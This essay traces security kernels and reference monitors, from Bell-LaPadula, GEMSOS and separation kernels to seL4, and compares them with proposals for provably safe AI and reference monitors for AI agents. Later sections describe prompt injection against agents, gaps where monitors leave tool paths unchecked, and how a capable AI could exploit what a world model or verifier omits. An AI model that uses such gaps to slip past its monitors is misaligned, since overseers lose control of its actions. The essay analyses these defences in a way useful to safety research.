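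Accounts differ on why Digital cancelled the kernel. Schell told Muehlhauser that export controls were a major reason, quoting a 1991 retrospective in which Paul Karger, one of the kernel's designers, called the controls on B3 and A1 systems "extremely onerous" and said they would probably have interfered with many sales. Lipner says the market was insufficient. These explanations are compatible, since export controls remove foreign buyers from an already small market. The VAX team's 1990 paper, written before the cancellation, mentions both the "limited market" for A1 systems and the likelihood of export controls.

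Vendors also complained about the evaluations. IBM expected a C2 rating for its security product RACF and got C1. Evaluators and vendors used an online forum, which grew to more than 2,500 entries, to argue over what counted as a "named object." Evaluators also demanded design documents that the Orange Book did not clearly require. But the disputes Lipner describes mostly concern C2 and B1, and the number of evaluations completed at those classes rose anyway. The total across all classes peaked at 17 in 1994. Vendors put up with difficult evaluations when customers needed the rating. Delay probably did more harm at A1, since few commercial vendors can wait as long for a rating as the GEMSOS vendor did.

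The last explanation is that the policy itself suited few users. The Naval Research Laboratory tried a military email system based on the Bell-LaPadula model and found it almost unusable. The model's write rule stops a mail program running at Top Secret from sending an unclassified reply, so designers have to exempt the program.

### Rushby's objection

John Rushby, then at the University of Newcastle upon Tyne, had centred his criticism of security kernels on this problem. His *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981) uses the example of a print spooler, the program that queues files for a printer. If the queued files all have the highest label, ordinary users cannot check on their own print jobs. If each file keeps its owner's label, the spooler must run at the highest level to read them all. It then cannot delete a file after printing it, because deletion counts as writing to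 a lower level. Designers therefore made the spooler a trusted process, which is allowed to break the write rule.

The ACCAT Guard was an extreme case. It passed messages between a highly classified system and a less classified one, and a human officer had to approve messages going down. The Guard ran on KSOS, the secure Unix kernel, whose policy forbade all downward flow, so trusted processes had to bypass the kernel to do the Guard's main job. Verifying those processes took far more effort than planned.

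Rushby concluded that proving the kernel correct does not prove the system secure. The trusted processes need proofs too, and the Bell-LaPadula model did not specify what to prove about them. This objection applies to GEMSOS, where trusted processes are called multilevel subjects. It is weaker when a system needs only a few trusted processes, or when, as in GEMSOS, the kernel confines each one to a limited range of levels.

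His alternative was to start with an imaginary system in which every component has its own computer, with wires only between components that need to communicate. A file server would enforce the rules for files and a print server the rules for printing. A *separation kernel* then runs all the components on one machine, giving each an environment indistinguishable from that of a separate computer. The kernel only keeps the components apart and provides the permitted channels, without using classifications.

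This gives the kernel's proof a precise goal. Suppose there are two components, Red and Black, with no channel between them. Let s be the state of the real machine, and let R(s) and B(s) be the states of the private machines that Red and Black appear to have. Whenever the kernel carries out an operation f for Red, two conditions must hold:

- R(f(s)) = f′(R(s)), where f′ is the corresponding operation on Red's private machine. Red sees exactly what it would see if it had its own computer.
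- B(f(s)) = B(s). Black sees no change at all.

Four more conditions cover input and output devices and the choice of the next operation. Rushby handles permitted channels by "cutting" them, giving the two ends of each shared object different names. If the components are then completely isolated, the channels he cut were the only channels between them.

A British defence laboratory had already built such a kernel for a PDP-11/34. It took up about 5,000 words of memory, partly because it had a small fixed set of components, had no scheduler, and did not let devices write directly to memory.

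The print server and file server still depend on each other and still need to be verified. Rushby admits that verifying them is just as hard as before, but argues that their interactions are easier to state when each component has a definite function. For a general-purpose multilevel system, his design moves much of the verification work out of the kernel but does not eliminate it.

Schell was unimpressed by MILS, an approach based on separation kernels. In 2014 he listed it among the government-backed efforts that had never delivered a Class A1 evaluation. By then no system could get one, because an international scheme called the Common Criteria had replaced the Orange Book. A commercial separation kernel, INTEGRITY-178B from Green Hills Software, passed a demanding evaluation under that scheme in 2008.

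### What seL4 added

In 2009 a team at the Australian research institute NICTA completed the kind of proof that Class A1 had left for the future. Their kernel, seL4, has about 8,700 lines of C. Using a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof, they showed that the C code does only what its specification allows. This rules out classes of programming error such as writing past the end of a buffer. Later work extended the result to the compiled code for some ARM processors, which removed the need to trust the compiler.

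Correct code can still implement an insecure specification, so the team also proved that seL4, if set up properly, keeps information from flowing between partitions except where the configuration permits it. This is close to what Rushby wanted from a separation kernel.

The seL4 proofs assume that the hardware matches its model, that the start-up code and a few hundred lines of assembly language are correct, and that devices cannot write to memory without restriction. The information-flow proof does not cover timing channels. Whoever configures the system must also choose the right permissions, because seL4, unlike GEMSOS, has no built-in policy about classifications.

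By 2025 seL4 was an open-source project under its own foundation, with proofs for certain configurations on ARM, x86 and RISC-V processors. Not every processor had the full set of proofs, and the verified versions ran on a single core.

### Schell's remaining hard problems

In 2001 Schell published a list of six unsolved problems in high-assurance security. He told Muehlhauser in 2014 that it was still a reasonable list. Progress on the problems since 2001 has been uneven.

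1. **Trap doors in hardware.** This was the one area where Schell saw valuable results by 2014, from research on hardware verification. Verifying a chip's design does not establish that the factory made that design, however.
2. **Trap doors in development tools.** Researchers have built compilers with machine-checked proofs of correctness, such as CompCert. Most software still depends on unverified tools. In 2024 an engineer discovered a trap door in XZ Utils, a compression package used in many Linux systems, after noticing that logins had become slightly slower. Its author had hidden part of it in the files that control how the package is built.
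3. **Covert timing channels.** These turned out to be worse than most people had thought. In 2018 researchers published the Spectre and Meltdown attacks, which use timing to recover secrets that processors expose when they execute instructions ahead of time. There are defences against particular attacks but no general solution.
4. **Covert channels in end-to-end encryption.** An encryption device has to leave addresses readable so that the network can deliver each packet, and a Trojan horse can hide data in them. Rushby proposed a small "censor" to check what bypasses the encryption, which would reduce the leak without eliminating it. Padding messages and sending them at a constant rate also help, but they waste capacity.
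5. **Formal methods for matching source code to a specification, and object code to source.** Progress has been greatest here. The seL4 proofs did both for a small kernel, though most software is far larger and has no formal specification.
6. **Denial of service.** A kernel can refuse every forbidden access and still let one program stop the others from working. In the British separation kernel, each component ran until it chose to give up the processor. Modern kernels can limit each program's share of processor time, but they cannot stop an attacker from flooding the network connection outside the machine.

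## The kernel idea in arguments for provably safe AI

MIRI, which published the 2014 interview with Schell, works on the risks of future AI systems. Muehlhauser asked him whether anyone had started research on a computer security or safety problem one or two decades before it became urgent because they expected the solution to take that long. He suggested the "confinement problem", Butler Lampson's 1973 name for the problem of stopping a program from leaking the data it works on.

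Schell's answer was "a definite yes". He said that the military had recognised essentially the same problem years earlier, in the form of multilevel security, and that the Anderson panel had planned the kind of long programme Muehlhauser meant. The example fits only partly, because two groups at the Pentagon already wanted to share a machine and the need was immediate. The panel did prepare early for attackers, since in 1972 it had no evidence that anyone had planted trap doors in system software.

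Schell did not expect to find many other examples of such efforts, and said that even the few he knew were not notable for delivering results when the challenge arrived. He mentioned Multics and Intel's hardware for segmentation and rings, both early investments in security that earned little. He wanted researchers to work on his list of hard problems and also to build complete secure versions of common components, such as network storage, because only a working implementation shows whether a design is practical.

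Neither man mentioned AI, and Schell does not appear to have taken up the subject later. In *Episode 3* of their security podcast, Blakley and Cranor (2022) talked with Schell about the place of high-assurance systems in the twenty-first century, but their published summary does not mention AI.

Proposals for provably safe AI resemble security kernels, but they mostly don't acknowledge a debt to them, and AI safety researchers seldom name Schell or GEMSOS. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) mentions neither Schell nor the reference monitor in its main text. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) uses seL4 as its example of a verified operating system. Papers on AI agents do refer to reference monitors, and *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) cites the Anderson Report for the idea.

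### From proof-carrying code to a verified firewall

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro built their 2023 proposal on proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s. Each program comes with a formal proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is extremely hard. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker for one proof language that is only 300 lines of Python. An untrusted AI could write both the program and the proof, because a false proof would fail the check.

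Tegmark and Omohundro also wanted hardware that runs nothing without an acceptable proof. If terrorists tried to make a virus, the processors running their AI, the DNA synthesiser and the drones for spreading it would each work only if given a proof of safety. They considered neural networks too messy to verify, so they expected AI to turn what the networks had learned into ordinary code, which would be deployed instead.

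A year later Dalrymple and colleagues described a wider family of proposals called guaranteed safe AI. Each has three components. A *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable, a *world model* describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, and a *verifier* produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification, relative to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm. In their example of an AI that screens DNA sequences before a machine makes them, the specification requires the AI to reject sequences that could help produce pathogens, and the world model relates molecular structure to disease. The AI has to establish whether each sequence's risk is below a set limit.

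"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks possible versions of each component. Specifications range from none (level 0) to a complete account of everything people might want (level 7). Verifiers range from no quantitative guarantee (level 0) to a proof short enough for a person to read (level 10), and only levels 8 to 10 count as strong. Ordinary testing of AI models is near the bottom of the verifier scale.

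David Dalrymple led an attempt to build such a system at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. The programme, Safeguarded AI, originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said the programme had dropped its plan to fund a team developing specialised AI for the job because general models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the abilities anyway.

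In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that £18 million moved from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof. She also judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids and other infrastructure. The programme has thus moved away from a general gatekeeper for AI and towards secure software, which was Schell's subject.

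### What corresponds to what

| Security kernel | Guaranteed safe AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Policy on who may read and write what | Safety specification | A policy concerns access, while a specification may concern harm |
| Model of subjects, objects and labels | World model | The kernel stores the labels, while a world model has to describe events outside the computer |
| Proof that the kernel's design enforces the policy | Verifier and its guarantee | One proof covers the kernel for all programs, while a verifier may have to check each new AI system or output |
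| Untrusted program | Untrusted AI | A capable AI may be better at finding what the model leaves out |

In the third row, "verifier" can refer to either of two jobs. A kernel checks requests while programs run, and its designers prove beforehand that those checks are adequate. Dalrymple and colleagues include both proofs made in advance and checks at run time. They describe an arrangement in which the verifier must approve every output before it reaches the world, which is the version closest to a reference monitor.

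The best argument for the comparison concerns prediction. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding whether a given program A is harmless. The designers of a kernel K prove a different kind of statement:

*For every program A, the system made up of K and A obeys the policy.*

The proof examines only the kernel's operations, and the basic security theorem extends the result to every sequence of them, no matter which program requests them or why. The proof therefore covers a Trojan horse written by a brilliant AI as well as Bob's text editor, because both have the same kernel calls available.

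This matters because nobody can predict what a large neural network will do by reading it, and testing has the same problem that Anderson's tiger teams had. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation beforehand.

But such a proof covers only the machine it describes. The Bell-LaPadula model leaves out timing, for example, and a more capable program is more likely to exploit whatever a model leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have compromised formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware. They suggest extending the proofs down to memory, sensors and processors. That would close some gaps, but it would require a larger model, which would also have to be right.

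### Labels and harm

The kernel stores the label on Alice's supply list, and no program can change it. The kernel can therefore compute exactly, from its own tables, whether one label dominates another. No table records whether a molecule will poison someone, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physical laws would not settle the question, because the answer depends on facts about human cells that have to come from observation.

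GEMSOS also leaves people to decide whether the supply list should be Secret. The Anderson panel had mostly dropped the idea of software that could decide this by reading the content. A monitor that must recognise harmful actions from their content has to make the kind of judgement that the kernel's designers could leave to people.

Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, asked whether a kernel could guarantee properties other than security. He concluded that it can rigorously guarantee that "certain faults of commission" will not occur. In a fault of commission, a system does something it should not do. In a fault of omission, it fails to do something it should. One can write the guarantee a kernel offers as

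*P(α) for every sequence α of operations that programs could request,*

where P means that nothing forbidden has happened. An empty sequence satisfies such a condition, so a system that does nothing passes.

In the BOMARC missile system, for example, a small verified mechanism between the computer and the missile could block every launch command unless people had turned their keys, but it could not ensure that the missile launches when bombers are coming. That depends on the large program running on the computer.

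Refusing a request is always safe under a secrecy policy, but it may not be in other settings. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose controller nobody should simply switch off at speed. They want a trustworthy backup system that can bring the car to a safe state. That backup would be much more than a kernel because it would have to steer the car.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) takes up the same problem for modern AI. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers need a near-complete understanding of any component that safety depends on, and that nobody can have this for a neural network. They would therefore trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that guard it. But a guard for a car has to know where the other cars are, and it usually needs AI to find out, so part of the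 untrusted technology ends up inside the guard. They look for ways to reduce this problem, such as combining different kinds of sensors and models. Their 2025 revision calls guaranteed safe AI "speculative". The objection is serious coming from Rushby, who has spent decades working on verified systems and wants the approach to work where it can.

### The proponents' replies

Dalrymple and colleagues first answer that a world model can include an estimate of its own uncertainty. Suppose an AI provably meets its specification for n steps according to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The AI then meets the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability for a plan of 1,000 steps is only 37 percent. Raising it to 99 percent would require an ε of about one in 100,000.

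The calculation is sound, but someone has to justify ε. An AI that searches for plans the verifier will accept may well find situations where the model is wrong, so an error rate measured in ordinary use could be far too low. The authors make a similar point about specifications: a proxy for harm that works in normal conditions can fail once a system optimises against it.

Their second reply is that an AI can only pose a great danger if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that accurate models of the world are possible. This isn't enough, because the AI's model may exist only as numbers inside a network that nobody can inspect. Also, as Schell said, an attacker needs only one workable plan, while the defender's model has to be right about all of them.

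They also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. That is a good reason to prefer a world model to testing alone. But a kernel needs few assumptions about the world, and guaranteed safe AI does not share that advantage.

People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose allowing for a range of things a person might do and requiring the AI to be safe in every case, just as a kernel has to be secure across the range of things a program might do. But no answer is provably safe if the range includes a person who does something terrible after reading a harmless answer. Excluding such people avoids this problem, but someone has to justify the exclusion.

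Their most convincing reply is the more modest one that many useful specifications do not mention harm. For example, a specification can require that nobody can log into a computer without valid credentials, or that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain listed pathogens. Both prohibit faults of commission involving things a machine can identify, and kernels should be good at preventing such faults according to Rushby's analysis.

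### Reference monitors for AI agents

An AI agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that do things like send an email or pay an invoice. The point where the agent calls a tool is a natural place for a reference monitor, and in 2026 researchers published many designs that put one there.

The mechanism most like a kernel is the "capability monitor" in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026). Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that an agent will read. The monitor tracks which tools the agent may use. Trusted inputs can add tools, and reading from an untrusted source removes some. Suppose an assistant can browse the web and send email, and its designer has marked email for removal. Once the assistant reads a stranger's web page, it can no longer send email, even if it tries to follow instructions planted there.

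The monitor checks only where the text came from, so it does not need a detector for malicious instructions. GEMSOS's integrity labels work on a similar principle. The drawback is similar too, because the assistant cannot email anyone a summary of even a harmless page.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* comes closer to guaranteed safe AI. When the agent proposes a tool call t in state s, the monitor computes the state that would follow, s′ = Δ(s, t), and blocks the call if the policy forbids s′. Δ is a small world model, and it is manageable because it covers only the facts that the policy mentions.

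*Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) describes another design with a more ambitious policy. A separate program with fixed rules sits between a financial agent and the payment system. The agent proposes an exact transaction. If the amount, recipient, approvals and other fields satisfy the rules, the program issues a signed permission that works once and only for that transaction. This addresses the kind of flaw that Karger and Schell exploited in Multics, where a user could alter a request after the check.

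*Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) instead builds the monitor into the kernel of an experimental operating system. The monitor checks tool calls in six stages, one of which uses a language model to classify the call as safe or dangerous.

| Requirement | Gong and colleagues | Son |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-proof | The agent cannot alter a signed permission, provided the institution protects its keys | Agents run in a sandbox without access to the monitor's memory, provided the sandbox and kernel have no exploitable flaws |
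| Always invoked | Required by the design, but each institution must show that no other route to payment exists | The monitor checks 43 of 59 paths; ten others only read or touch nothing protected, and six reach protected resources unchecked |
| Small enough to analyse | Fixed rules make analysis feasible, but the evidence consists of tests | About 286,000 lines of code for the whole system, plus a language model |

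Son deserves credit for the figures on mediation, which replace an earlier claim that the monitor covered every path. Size is the bigger problem. Anderson already considered GCOS far too large to analyse, and nobody knows how to analyse a language model of any size completely. Yet the system's performance depends heavily on its language model. When Son removed the model, the system's F1 score, which combines the share of dangerous calls it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, fell from 0.789 to 0.357 on 101 test prompts.

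Gong and colleagues avoid this by limiting what they try to decide. In 36 simulated attacks, an agent with direct access to payments carried out all 36, one with checks in its own software carried out 20, and the separate program allowed none. All three allowed the eight legitimate transactions. No live language model took part, and Gong and colleagues say a mandatory check should produce exact results like these, so the test mainly shows that the mechanism works as designed. They add that software can enforce a spending limit and record a signed statement that goods arrived, but people have to judge whether the limit was sensible.

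*Kairos* (2026) states that whether an action is authorised often depends on intentions that nobody can specify in advance. A monitor that can only allow or refuse will then block some legitimate work or let some attacks through. The design partly addresses this by holding back an action's effects and checking them before release. In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026) define in detail when an approved action may run. They note that their design does not establish, among other things, that the recorded intent is correct, that the evidence is true or that every path goes through the check.

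### Cheaper proofs

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that people had verified systems such as seL4 only "with gargantuan effort", and predicted that AI would soon do such work quickly. That prediction has held up well. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026), dozens of AI agents working under one researcher wrote the proof in 11 days.

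AI has also started to verify systems software. In *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, the programming-languages researcher Fonseca reports that the AI company Harmonic applied its agent Aristotle to a C library for arithmetic on very large numbers. The agent fixed bugs and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original.

If AI makes proofs easy to produce, it could supply them for the weakest parts of the Class A1 argument, the informal links from specification to source code and from source code to object code. It could also relax Anderson's third requirement, since the enforcing mechanism need not be so small if machines can analyse a large program completely. The program that checks the proofs still has to be small, and so does the specification, because people have to read it.

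It is much less clear that correct specifications have become easier to write. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and mathematicians have agreed for centuries on what that means. Harmonic's agent could use the old version of the library as its specification, although a proof of equivalence also carries over any unnoticed mistakes in the original. A requirement such as "the assistant never deceives a customer" has neither a short, agreed statement nor an older program to copy.

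Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions as proofs become automatic, and her programme funds tools to help people write and audit them. AI can do some of this work. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having it criticise a draft or generate cases in which two candidate specifications conflict, so that people can choose between concrete examples. But an AI that drafts both the specification and the proof could introduce an error that no later check would catch. The Anderson panel wanted cleared staff to write the kernel because it worried about subversion, and that worry then applies to whoever writes the specification.
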